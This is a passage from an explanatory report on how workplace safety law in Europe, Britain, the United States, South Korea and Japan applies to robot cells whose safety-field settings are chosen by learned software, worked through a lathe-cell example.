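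The AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Workers may also lose this protection, because the duty is not among the provisions that still apply to machinery and the Commission does not have to carry it over in the delegated acts. It would fit poorly in Annex III, which governs how manufacturers design machines, not how employers introduce them.

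The timetable is another weakness. The Commission is legally required to act by August 2028, but the EU has already postponed the AI Act's deadline once. If the Commission is late, the July amendment would not make the AI Act's requirements apply directly to machinery in the meantime.

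## How have workplace safety authorities in Britain and Europe approached it?

Workplace safety law applies even when a dangerous change of settings does not make the employer a manufacturer under the Machinery Regulation. Product law mainly covers a machine when a company sells it or first puts it into service, while workplace law binds the employer for as long as people work with it.

Two EU directives set the minimum requirements. The 1989 Framework Directive (89/391/EEC) sets out employers' general duties, and the 2009 Work Equipment Directive (*Directive 2009/104/EC*) adds duties for machines and tools. Member states turn both into national law and may set stricter rules. Britain has kept the equivalent rules it made as an EU member, the *Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998* (PUWER).

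### Who is responsible for a setting

Under the Work Equipment Directive, employers must maintain a machine so that it stays compliant "throughout its working life". PUWER expressly counts programming and setting as use of the equipment, so an engineer who changes a field size needs the same training and information as any other user.

PUWER also requires employers to take effective measures that either keep people away from dangerous parts or stop those parts before anyone enters the danger zone. A field 31 cm too small for a heavy blank doesn't reliably do either, so the employer would probably be in breach even if nobody had been hurt.

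If a learned selector chose that field, the employer would still be responsible. PUWER requires employers, so far as is reasonably practicable, to make due allowance for expected faults when choosing control systems. Anyone who buys a selector that recognises blanks from camera images should expect it to sometimes mistake one blank for another.

PUWER also applies to others who control the equipment or how people use it, to the extent of their control, but not to a company that has sold the equipment. A supplier that rents out a selector and keeps adjusting it remotely might therefore share the employer's duties.

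Sellers have duties under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. In an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the British government confirmed that these duties cover AI and machine learning software. The Act requires whatever testing is necessary to show that a product is safe, but leaves designers and suppliers to decide which tests to use.

### What a changed setting triggers

Suppose the employer introduces the much heavier workpiece, which needs a larger field. The change triggers four kinds of duty.

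| Duty | EU directives | Britain | In the lathe cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the risks and adapt the safety measures when circumstances change | Review the assessment after a significant change, under separate regulations from 1999 | Measure the new braking value and recalculate the field |
| Inspection | A competent person inspects after installation and after exceptional events such as modification work | Much the same, but PUWER does not name modification as an example | Repeat the stopping test and keep the result |
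| Information and training | Train users, and tell everyone in the immediate area about changes that affect them | Train users and those who supervise them | Show the loaders, and the people at the next bench, where the robot now stops |
| Consultation | Consult workers or their representatives, including on new technology | The same, under separate regulations from 1977 and 1996 | Discuss the new boundary before production starts |

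Under the Work Equipment Directive, the duty to inform workers covers relevant changes to equipment in their immediate work area, even if they never use it. This would include a colleague whose bench is beside the lathe cell.

The inspection duty is narrower, covering equipment exposed to conditions that cause dangerous deterioration. A robot cell falls under it because the robot's brakes wear, though an employer could argue that a new scanner setting isn't deterioration. The directive also names modification work as a reason for a special inspection. In *Inspection of work equipment*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises employers not to use equipment that needs an inspection unless they know it has taken place.

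These duties suit changes that people make occasionally. If software switches the field ten times a day, the switches are not exceptional events, and a competent person could not inspect the cell every time. Neither the directives nor PUWER spells out what to do in this case, but a sensible reading is that the employer must assess and inspect the whole arrangement before first use: every field on the list, the conditions for selecting each one, and whatever prevents a wrong choice. A retrained model or a new field would then count as a modification.

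PUWER complicates runtime selection because it requires someone to deliberately operate a control to make any change in operating conditions that increases the risk, unless the change results from the "normal operating cycle of an automatic device". Mistakenly switching to the small field for a heavy blank increases the risk, unlike the planned switch for a light one, and it is debatable whether such a misclassification belongs to the normal cycle. The employer would be in a stronger position if a separate weight measurement had to confirm the switch.

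### HSE's approach to AI

HSE regulates AI that affects health and safety in the workplaces it oversees, and polices the design, manufacture and supply of machinery for use at work. It could therefore investigate both the employer who runs the lathe cell and the company that supplied the selector.

Most of the law HSE enforces sets goals without prescribing how to reach them, so HSE considers that this law already applies to AI. Employers must assess the risks from any use of AI that affects health and safety, including cyber security threats, and reduce them "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under British law, an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. An employer whose robot could crush someone would therefore struggle to justify leaving out an inexpensive weight sensor.

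HSE wants employers eventually to manage AI like any other risk. The advantage is that their duty does not depend on whether a frozen model counts as "self-evolving", a question that causes much trouble in EU product law. But employers cannot look up how many test stops are enough or how long a silent trial should last.

At the end of 2025, HSE described its future work on AI only in general terms. Its later overview lists specific plans for 2026/27, including new guidance on how health and safety regulation applies to AI. HSE has also reviewed key machinery safety standards to find ways to support the safe adoption of robotics and AI.

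Two other items on the list could be useful for shared cells. One is research into how people's performance changes when they leave more of their thinking to AI. It concerns major hazard industries, but an engineer who approves a machine's proposals all day may face the same problem. The other is a public consultation on the rules for reporting workplace injuries, which will include ideas for a digital service. If the new form recorded whether software had selected a safety setting, HSE could begin to count the accidents in which this played a part.

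### An inspector among the researchers

HSE was most directly involved with learned safeguards in shared cells through CSI:Cobot, the British project that tested an overhead camera. According to the University of York's *CSI:Cobot*, the project also examined simulated copies of cells, automatically generated safety controllers, and protection against intruders.

Nicholas Hall, an HSE principal specialist inspector for advanced automation and cyber security, was the project's regulatory partner. According to the University of York's *Making safety assurance "regulator friendly"*, Hall joined weekly meetings, explained hazards to the researchers and recommended features that would make the simulated cell reflect real risks. Hall also ran a workshop for 20 people from HSE, industry and the universities, where the topics included what might need to change in standards or legislation.

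Hall sees regulators moving from an attitude of "AI + safety = no thanks" towards accepting that development in this direction is necessary. Hall also helps write international standards, and expects that work on ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing machinery risks, may reflect this thinking about what employers should consider before using AI near a machinery safety system.

Hall only advised a research project, which does not mean that HSE approved the camera. The University of York also reports that HSE was developing a policy on the assurance of autonomous systems, but HSE's later overview of its AI work lists no such policy.

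### What the 2023 sandbox covered

A regulatory sandbox lets companies try new technology in cooperation with the regulator. HSE set one up in 2023 for construction, under the name Industrial Safetytech Regulatory Sandbox, to examine the practical barriers that keep building firms from adopting new safety technology. HSE's *Sharing knowledge and new technologies from the world's first Industrial Safetytech Regulatory Sandbox* introduces five of the companies that took part:

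- FYLD turns video and audio from building sites into risk assessments, with the help of machine learning.
- HAL Robotics makes software for programming robots and planning the movements of several robots working together.
- PLINX uses wireless sensors to restrict access to hazardous areas.
- Machine Eye uses deep learning to recognise people near a machine and judge how they are likely to interact with it.
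- EAVE makes ear defenders that record noise.

HSE does not describe any of the five as a project on shared cells. Machine Eye comes closest, since a robot cell also has to recognise people near a machine, but HSE presents the company's product as support for decision making, not as a device that sets a robot's speed or field. HAL Robotics works on robot movement, but HSE's description does not mention the choice of safety settings.

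HSE is exploring an innovation hub that would use the sandbox approach to help bring new technology to market, including products that use AI. A supplier of field selectors would be a good candidate, because a silent trial observed by HSE could establish what evidence an inspector would accept.

### Guidance on collaborative robots

On 10 June 2026, HSE announced that it would create its first joint guidance with industry, on robots that work alongside people, in *Britain’s health and safety regulator to create its first ever joint industry guidance* (2026). Its partners are the trade association Automate UK, the Manufacturing Technology Centre and the Regulatory Innovation Office, a government body that tries to remove obstacles to new technology.

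Automate UK hopes the guidance will increase sales. The industry estimates that 15 to 20% of customer enquiries about automation stall purely because of uncertainty about safety, according to Automation Magazine's *This will create Britain’s first regulatory guidance for collaborative robotics*. Automate UK expects the adoption of collaborative robots to rise by 25% by the end of 2027. Both figures come from an industry that sells robots, and the article gives no method for either.

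The first stage covers collaborative robots in general, and AI embedded in robots is left to a second stage. To prepare for the second stage, the Regulatory Innovation Office planned meetings in the summer of 2026 on tools such as synthetic testing, which could help regulators and companies judge whether a robot is safe. For a field selector, such testing could simulate faults that rarely occur in real production.

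HSE said the first stage would launch "this summer", but did not make clear whether it meant the finished guidance or the work on it. No finished guidance seems to have appeared for either stage by early December 2026. An employer installing a learned selector in Britain therefore has to rely on the general law, the robot standards and the existing international guidance on AI in safety functions.

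The guidance will not be legislation, but the law firm Mills & Reeve expects it to become an important reference point for judging compliance (*Health and Safety Executive announces plans to create joint industry guidance*, 2026). If so, the second stage could matter a great deal, because an employer who departed from the guidance would probably have to explain why the alternative was equally safe.

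### Rules, guidance and research in Germany and France

In Germany, the binding duties are in general laws that do not mention learning selectors. As Gesmann-Nuissl and Meyer explain, the Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health requires a risk assessment before work equipment goes into service, ideally before the employer selects it. The assessment must cover psychological as well as physical stress, and employers must review it regularly. Gesmann-Nuissl and Meyer also report an argument that employers may have to use robots where these make the work safer than traditional methods. The same reasoning could one day favour a learned safeguard if somebody showed that it protected people better than a scanner.

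Several public bodies have worked on robots and AI, but most of what they have produced is guidance or research.

| Body | Can it bind employers? | Work on robots and AI |
|---|---|---|
| DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers | The insurers can issue binding accident prevention regulations | Guidance on collaborative robots and, through DGUV Test, principles for assessing AI |
| IFA, DGUV's research institute | No | Development of test methods for AI in machinery |
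| BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety | No | Research on robots and AI at work |
| INRS, France's institute for workplace safety | No | A study of future uses of AI, and research on placing barriers with reinforcement learning |
| EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency | No | Reports, case studies and campaigns |

DGUV Test published its principles as principles for assessing products, not as an accident prevention regulation, and they do not completely exclude AI from the decision-maker. Gesmann-Nuissl and Meyer, however, list them among the legal sources and summarise them as prohibiting learning systems from making safety-critical decisions. The ban they describe concerns systems that keep learning, so it would not automatically cover a frozen selector.

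BAuA led a large project for EU-OSHA with the universities of Leicester and Essex and the consultancy Milieu. BAuA's *Overview of Policies, Research and Practices in Relation to Advanced Robotics* describes how the researchers reviewed the literature, surveyed EU-OSHA's national contact points, interviewed experts and then studied workplaces that already used the technology. They published eight policy briefs, eleven case studies and five shorter case descriptions. The cases range from palletising to fact checking and include the Slovenian plant where a robot arm lifts car parts. Judging by their titles, none of the sixteen cases is about software that chooses safety settings.

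According to KAN (2023), INRS began studying in 2022 how AI might be used to prevent accidents and illness up to 2035. Two of the study's three main subjects were advanced robots that work beside people or take over dangerous tasks, and sensors and AI-controlled systems that make the working environment safer. INRS found that recognition technology had made spectacular progress and saw considerable potential for using it to protect workplaces.

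On the advice of a working group, INRS left technologies that mainly serve economic interests out of its study, even if they might indirectly improve working conditions. That is reasonable for a study of prevention, but companies may well introduce learned safety settings primarily to save floor space or shorten cycles. Bajrami and colleagues' camera system has such a purpose. Safety institutes could therefore most need to examine tools that nobody markets as safety technology.

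### Do the rules leave a gap for robots that learn?

Gesmann-Nuissl and Meyer argue that European workplace law still rests on the 1989 assumption that employers can identify and predict every risk. A robot that adapts may behave differently next month, so a single assessment soon becomes outdated. They want continuous assessment but see no explicit legal basis for it.

This goes too far as a description of the employer's duty. The Framework Directive requires employers to adapt their safety measures to changing circumstances, and the German ordinance requires regular reviews, as Gesmann-Nuissl and Meyer themselves report. If the selector in the lathe cell began to choose smaller fields, the employer could not rely on last year's assessment.

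The criticism is stronger when applied to how the employer would learn of a change. At least one person knows that the assessment needs another look when an engineer changes a field, but perhaps nobody does when a model changes its own behaviour. The directives do not require an alert or a log of the selector's choices, and they do not specify whether a retrained model calls for a new assessment. The Machinery Regulation's records are for product authorities, not employers.

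Gesmann-Nuissl and Meyer suggest reviewing the risk assessment after every significant software or AI update, and recording updates and new training data as part of the company's safety organisation. Both would help, and employers can do both without a new law. They also raise the possibility of a separate legal category for AI-related hazards. This seems less useful, because workers need the same protection against a crushed hand whether a learned selector or an engineer made the mistake.

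Some legal scholars go further and want a single EU regulation for "smart" collaborative robots, combining the rules on workplace safety and AI. They worry less about the size of a field than about robots that enforce safety rules on their own initiative, perhaps against the people they work with. They ask how programmers, managers and owners should share liability if such a decision injures someone. The amendment of July 2026 was a small step in that direction, but only for manufacturers, and it does not change what an employer has to do when a selector's behaviour drifts.

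### Contractors

Outside technicians often do the dangerous work of maintenance and fault clearing. Gesmann-Nuissl and Meyer argue that the law protects them poorly, partly because they usually don't receive the host company's training.

The written rules provide fairly complete protection. The Framework Directive requires employers who share a workplace to cooperate and inform each other of risks, and the host must make sure outside workers have received appropriate instructions. German law likewise requires the companies to coordinate. In Britain, PUWER applies to the contractor for its own staff and to the host to the extent of its control. HSE's *Safe use of work equipment* (2014), the official code of practice and guidance on PUWER, confirms that the regulations cover a company whose employees use equipment it doesn't own.

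The weakness is that the host's information can be outdated or incomplete. Suppose a technician who services the lathe twice a year learned in March that the robot stops when anyone comes within 1.51 m. By September, the company has installed a selector that sometimes uses a 1.2 m field, and the technician has no reason to suspect that the instruction is out of date. Even a conscientious host might struggle to describe every condition under which a neural network chooses the smaller field.

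Gesmann-Nuissl and Meyer hope to close this gap with the AI Act's duty to ensure AI literacy, meaning enough knowledge to use an AI system competently. They read the duty as covering outside staff too, and would like lawmakers to write a similar one into national workplace law. Since the amendment of July 2026, the AI Act's duty no longer appears to apply to high-risk AI in machinery, which makes their 2025 proposal for workplace law more important.

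A technician who comes for two hours to replace a pump does not need to understand how a model makes decisions. If the host switches the selector off for the visit and applies one tested field, the technician has only one boundary to learn, and the host can describe it accurately.

### Is the law a barrier?

Andrew Curran, HSE's chief scientific adviser, said when announcing the guidance that there was "no barrier to adoption in health and safety law" but that fear of non-compliance was holding companies back. Oliver Selby, chair of Automate UK's British Automation and Robotics Association, also called the existing framework sufficient and blamed limited awareness of it.

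Curran's statement about collaborative robots in general is largely right, but companies have some reason to hesitate. PUWER requires fixed guards around dangerous parts wherever practicable, and permits other protective devices only where they are not. The minimum requirements of the Work Equipment Directive are more flexible, allowing either guards or devices that stop the movement in time. In the lathe cell, a complete fence would not be practicable because a worker has to reach the table many times a shift, but an inspector could reasonably ask why there is no fence on a side where nobody needs access. A few worked examples on this point in the guidance would probably help nervous buyers more than another assurance that the law is no obstacle.

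Curran and the critics are also addressing different issues. A law can permit a learned selector but still protect workers too little from it, or give employers too little help in judging it. The decision to leave embedded AI to a second stage suggests that HSE's partners do not consider those questions settled.

No authority in Britain, Germany or France, and no EU body, seems to have issued a rule, decision or enforcement notice specifically about AI-defined safety configurations. Inspectors would not need one to act. An HSE inspector who found the lathe cell running with a field 31 cm too small could order the employer to correct it, or stop the robot at once if the danger was serious, whether an engineer or a neural network had chosen the value. The notice would probably cite PUWER and the unprotected robot without mentioning AI, so the first such cases may be hard to recognise in the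 public record.

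## How would workplace rules in the United States, South Korea and Japan apply?

An American inspector who found the lathe cell running with a field 31 cm too small would also have to rely on general rules. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which is separate from the EU agency with a similar name, has no specific standards for robotics, according to its web page *Robotics*. None seems to be coming soon. J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists the rules that OSHA was planning in July 2026, and none of their titles mentions robots or AI.

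Unlike the United States, South Korea and Japan have rules written for industrial robots. These rules call for a fence or similar protection, but they allow employers to do without the fence under certain conditions.

### Guarding the cell during production

Two OSHA standards matter most for the lathe cell. The machine guarding standard, 29 CFR 1910.212, protects people while the machine is producing, and the lockout/tagout standard, 1910.147, protects people who service it. Where no specific standard applies, the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. States may run their own programmes with stricter rules.

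OSHA's most useful explanation of the guarding standard is its reply to a trade union that asked about safeguards for robotic shuttles in laundries (OSHA, 2005). OSHA said that training, warning lights, alarms, low chains and unlocked gates generally would not be enough, even in combination. If workers may enter the area where the machine moves, the employer needs fixed barriers, interlocked barriers that stop the motion, or presence-sensing devices that stop it "immediately".

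Under this reading, the lathe cell does not need a complete fence because its scanner is a presence-sensing device. But the arm takes 0.6 s to stop from 1 m/s, so "immediately" can only sensibly mean before a person reaches it. A scanner field that is 31 cm too small does not stop the arm in time, whether a person or an AI chose its size.

The letter also limits how an employer could use recordings of where people walk. Workers count as exposed if it is reasonably predictable that they will enter the danger zone, even inadvertently. So if a cleaner might predictably go to the back of the cell, an employer could not leave that area unguarded just because a camera recorded nobody there for three weeks.

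### When must the power be off?

Lockout means fixing a lock to a device that physically cuts off the energy, such as a disconnect switch, so that nobody can start the machine until the lock comes off. Tagout uses a warning tag instead. OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* does not count push buttons, selector switches and other parts of the control circuit as energy-isolating devices. Monitored standstill does not count as energy isolation either, because the motors keep their power.

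The standard covers servicing and maintenance but not normal production. This distinction is hard to apply in the lathe cell because a worker may do both at the same table within a minute. The accompanying table gives the most plausible reading of the standard for each task.

| Task in the lathe cell | Probable category | Protection required |
|---|---|---|
| Loading a blank or removing a part | Normal production | Guarding or presence sensing |
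| Brushing chips off the fixture after every few parts | Minor servicing, if routine, repetitive and integral to production | Effective alternative measures, otherwise lockout |
| Freeing a blank from the lathe, a few times a year | Servicing | Lockout |
| Fitting a new gripper and fixture | Setting up | Lockout |
| Trying out the new program at low speed | Setting up, with power needed for testing | Temporary power, in a fixed sequence of steps |
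| Choosing a new program at a panel outside the cell | Setting up, but nobody is within reach | Guarding, as in production |

Loading is the easiest case because placing a blank is part of the machine's intended use. If the blank jams and the worker reaches in to free it, the task becomes servicing, even though the worker's hand is in the same place, because OSHA's definition of servicing expressly includes unjamming and cleaning.

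Cleaning can seem too minor a task to require locking out a robot. OSHA's technical manual on robots describes an accident in which a service worker wiped the reflector of a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor sent the signal to resume, and the robot struck the worker.

A changeover is "setting up", which the standard defines as any work that prepares a machine for normal production. OSHA (2006) cites the 1993 *Westvaco* case, in which the commission that reviews OSHA citations held that adjustments made to prepare for production cannot also be adjustments made during production. This decision counts against an employer who argues that ten changeovers a day are routine enough to fall under the exception for minor servicing.

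Whether lockout is required can therefore depend more on the timing of a task than on the task itself. OSHA accepts in the same letter that a worker may change a drill bit without lockout if the change is routine, repetitive and integral to production, and if other measures protect the worker. By analogy, swapping worn gripper fingers during an order might qualify, but swapping them to prepare for the next order would not.

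The engineer still needs power to try out the new program. OSHA (2024) allows this only while testing or positioning requires it, and gives a sequence:

1. Clear tools and materials from the machine.
2. Move people out of the danger area.
3. Remove the locks.
4. Restore power and protect people effectively during the test.
5. Cut the power and fit the locks again if more servicing follows.

If the engineer must stand near the arm during the test, the fourth step depends on safeguards such as the enabling button and the limit of 0.25 m/s. A wrong gripper length can make that limit ineffective, so a learning component that fills in tool data would affect a protection that OSHA's exception requires.

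With lockout, a lock on the disconnect switch prevents the arm from starting even if the software begins the next order while an engineer is still behind the table. An employer who instead relies on the software to detect the engineer loses this safeguard, which works independently of the software.

### Could a field chosen by software replace the lock?

The employer may avoid lockout for brushing chips off the fixture by providing alternative measures. OSHA's *Lockout/Tagout*, a training page, gives examples such as special tools, interlocked guards, and local disconnects or control switches that only the person doing the work controls. The examples do not include a scanner field, but the list is not exhaustive.

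OSHA (2008) came closest to answering the question in a letter to the chewing gum maker Wrigley. The company wanted to use a programmable logic controller, an industrial computer, that cut the power through two switches in series. OSHA presumes such a system is ineffective because of hazards such as component failures, program errors and electrical surges. For minor servicing, the employer can overcome this presumption by doing a system hazard analysis of the specific equipment. For any other servicing, OSHA prohibits relying on the controller.

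Reliable hardware helps the employer's case. ISHN's *Understanding lockout/tagout regulations* quotes a 2003 letter in which OSHA accepted circuits that met the reliability requirements of an American machine tool standard as alternative protection for minor servicing. But the employer would also have to show that the software chooses the right field for the circuit to enforce.

Under these letters, a fixed 1.51 m field in the lathe cell could probably qualify if the analysis covered the scanner, the controller and the restart. A short list of tested fields could also qualify if the analysis covered every field and the cell blocked any change while somebody was inside.

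OSHA's conditions would be much harder to meet with a component that generates new field sizes. OSHA accepts a controller only for the activities that the equipment-specific analysis covers, and nobody can analyse a field before it exists. An employer might instead analyse a conventional checker that rejects unsafe fields, if the checker had its own measurements, but OSHA does not seem to have considered such a design.

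A switch at the table would be simpler. The worker would turn it off before picking up the brush and keep control of it until the job is done. Under OSHA's 2006 letter, the switch must follow good engineering practice and control all the hazardous energy. The worker's safety would then no longer depend on the size of the scanner field.

### The legal weight of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025

ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 is the American edition of the revised ISO 10218, with an added part for users. It is voluntary, and OSHA explained in its 2024 letter that an industry standard provides a means of complying with OSHA's standards only if the agency has adopted it or incorporated it by reference. On its robotics page, OSHA labels such documents "NOT OSHA regulations" and still lists the 2012 edition.

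The standard can still matter in court, because it is good evidence for two things OSHA has to show under the general duty clause: that the employer or the industry recognised the hazard, and that a feasible remedy existed. OSHA reported in a presentation that two general duty citations from 2020 to 2022 referred to robot industry standards. Both followed deaths. In one case, a machine struck somebody working in its automated path, and in the other, a robot pinned an employee against a guardrail.

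An employer can also cite a standard in its own defense. Control Engineering's *OSHA's Position On Machine Guarding* describes OSHA's policy on minor deviations, which lets an employer follow an industry guarding standard instead of OSHA's own if the industry standard clearly protects workers at least as well. OSHA (1991) referred to the same principle when a company asked about using a light curtain on a mill. The employer must show equal protection, which would be hard for a protective field that changes in ways nobody has tested.

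This defence has limited use in lockout cases. Two American standards describe "alternative methods" that control hazardous energy without isolating it, if a risk assessment supports them. In 2024, OSHA declined to recognise the standards' definition of these methods. A company could therefore follow the robot standard and still be cited because an engineer changed a gripper with the power on.

The 2012 edition adopts the older ISO text, which required a higher performance level for the emergency stop than the current edition does. An inspector working from the 2012 edition might question a cell that meets the current one, so the employer should keep the risk assessment that supports the lower level.

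Contracts can make the voluntary standard binding between companies. In its technical manual, OSHA advises employers to make sure the integrator has designed a safe application. It notes that employers usually do this by writing the robot standards into the contract and checking compliance at acceptance. A buyer of a learned selector could use the same clause to require the test results for every approved field.

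### What an American inspector might examine

The robot chapter of OSHA's technical manual, *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, prepares inspectors for factory visits. It is guidance and creates no duties of its own. It mentions that AI lets robot systems change programming functions in response to sensor data and that this can introduce new hazards, but it does not explain how to test such a system.

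Much of the chapter is nevertheless relevant to software that changes settings. It warns that one program may call another that uses a different speed or acceleration, which people near the robot may not expect. It recommends a separate risk assessment for each cell, even if two cells look identical, because one may be next to a wall and the other next to a walkway. The employer should keep the assessment and review it after any change to the application.

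The chapter also recommends checking the checksum of the safety settings, a short code calculated from all the stored values. A different code shows that a value has changed since the last inspection. This works well for a cell with one fixed configuration. But if software switches between stored fields, the checksum may stay the same while the active field changes. If software writes new values, the checksum may change so often that the inspector can no longer use it to tell an authorised change from a mistake. In both cases, the inspector would also need a log of which field was active, when, and with which workpiece.

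No OSHA standard specifically requires such a log. The documents that the employer must have come mainly from the lockout standard:

- a written procedure for isolating the machine's energy, unless the machine meets a narrow exemption;
- a certificate of the inspection of that procedure, at least once a year, with the machine, date and people involved;
- a certificate of training, with names and dates.

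The employer must also retrain workers when a change in machines or processes presents a new hazard, or when the isolation procedure changes. A much heavier workpiece could easily require retraining, but a planned switch between two fields already covered in training should not.

OSHA's lockout standard was its fourth most cited in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026). Occupational Health & Safety's *Lockout/Tagout's Evidence Gap* (2026) reports that missing documents account for more than 70% of lockout violations. OSHA could therefore cite an employer for lacking a written lockout procedure, even if the employer has a detailed safety case for its learned selector.

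No published citation seems to involve a safety setting that software chose. OSHA's *Standard Interpretations* lists the agency's letters on lockout up to November 2025, and only the one about laundry shuttles mentions robots in its title.

### A proposal on computer-based controls

PolicyRisk's *UL LLC Levels Up* (2025) reports that in December 2025 OSHA allowed the testing company UL to certify products to UL 3300, a standard for robots used in service, communication, information, education and entertainment. This change did not apply to factories.

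A planned change to the lockout standard could affect shared cells much more. OSHA's 2019 request for information, *The Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout)*, covered control-circuit devices and robotics. The resulting entry in the government's 2026 agenda, reproduced in SAFTENG's *OSHA Plans to submit another NPRM for LOTO in November*, set November 2026 as the date for a proposed rule. No proposal seems to have appeared by early December.

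In the agenda, OSHA acknowledges that computer-based controls conflict with the current standard and classifies the change as deregulatory. It argues that such controls may have become safer since it wrote the standard in 1989, and that the old rule holds back innovation. The change could also improve safety, because workers in a hurry may skip a lock that takes several minutes to fit but might use a reliable switch that takes a second.

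The argument is strongest for a device that holds the arm still until the worker releases it, and does not extend to software that determines whether the arm needs to be held still. If OSHA accepted both as computer-based controls, software that misclassified a workpiece or failed to detect a person could leave a maintenance worker unprotected. A new rule would be safer if it required the worker to keep control of the restart and barred the learning component from overriding that control.

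### South Korea: a fence unless the ministry accepts the robot

As of 2024, Article 223 of the South Korean labour ministry's Rules on Occupational Safety and Health Standards required employers to put a fence at least 1.8 m high around an operating robot, or a lower one if the robot's range made that height unnecessary. Where a fence was impossible, for instance because a conveyor passed through, employers had to install a sensing device such as a safety mat or light curtain.

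The exception applies if the minister recognises that the robot meets the safety requirements of Korean Industrial Standards or internationally accepted ones. The article does not mention AI, and a robot arm does not qualify just because its seller calls it collaborative. For a shared cell, the relevant evidence would show that the finished installation conforms, not just the arm.

In the lathe cell, a fence could cover the sides and a light curtain could protect the table. If the employer left the aisle side open and relied on the scanner, the cell would probably need the exception.

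Article 223 does not address what happens to that recognition when software changes a setting. The most sensible reading is that the recognition covers what the assessor examined. If the assessor tested the 1.2 m and 1.51 m fields and the condition for switching between them, switching should not end the exception. If the software produced a 1.35 m field, or the employer introduced the much heavier workpiece, the evidence would no longer describe the cell. The duty to fence could then apply again, a harsher consequence than having to update a document.

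### Japan: the employer's own assessment can be enough

Japan's equivalent is Article 150-4 of the Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health. If contact with an operating industrial robot could endanger workers, the employer must provide a fence or enclosure or take other necessary measures. The definition of an industrial robot excludes robots whose motors are all rated at 80 W or less.

The labour ministry's notice of 24 December 2013 gives employers two ways to let people and larger robots work together without a fence. The employer can carry out a risk assessment, take the necessary measures, and conclude that contact no longer endangers workers. It must keep a record of the result. Alternatively, the employer can use a robot designed, built and installed to ISO 10218. The makers and installers must have prepared a technical file and a declaration of conformity, and the employer must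 keep to the stated conditions of use.

Neither route requires a government permit for each configuration, so an automatic change does not literally cancel an approval, but it can remove the basis for operating the robot without a fence. An assessment of light and heavy blanks does not cover a much heavier workpiece, and an employer who exceeds the payload limit in the conditions of use cannot rely on the installer's declaration.

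The first route depends heavily on the employer's judgement. An employer could write that a learned selector leaves no danger without having tested how often it chooses the wrong field. The second route also involves the installer, who would have to describe the selector in the technical file. The 2013 notice refers to the 2011 editions of ISO 10218, so an employer with a cell built to the 2025 revision should check whether the ministry accepts that revision.

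### Approval, changes and evidence compared

The entries for South Korea and Japan describe the rules as they stood in 2024, and the answers about automatic changes are interpretations.

| | United States | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a configuration | No authority; the integrator and employer assess it | The ministry must recognise conformity if the employer omits the fence | The employer, or the makers and installers through their declaration |
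| Switching between tested fields | No new step if the assessment and training cover it | The exception should continue if the assessor examined the switching | No new step if the assessment or conditions of use cover it |
| A new field size or much heavier workpiece | Review of the assessment under OSHA's guidance; retraining if there is a new hazard | New evidence of conformity, or a fence | A new assessment or declaration, or a fence |
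| What an inspector could ask to see | Lockout procedures and certificates; also the risk assessment and test results | Evidence that the installation meets the standard | The recorded assessment, or the technical file and declaration |

An American employer can put a learned selector into service without prior approval, but may find out only after an accident that OSHA considers it inadequate. The South Korean exception gives more certainty beforehand but makes each unforeseen change more burdensome, which could discourage a company from correcting a poor field as well as from adopting an unsafe one.

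A supplier selling the same selector in all three countries could prepare one file with the approved fields, the stopping test for each, the conditions for switching and a log of every switch. The employer in the United States would still need to add a lock for the disconnect switch and a written procedure for using it.
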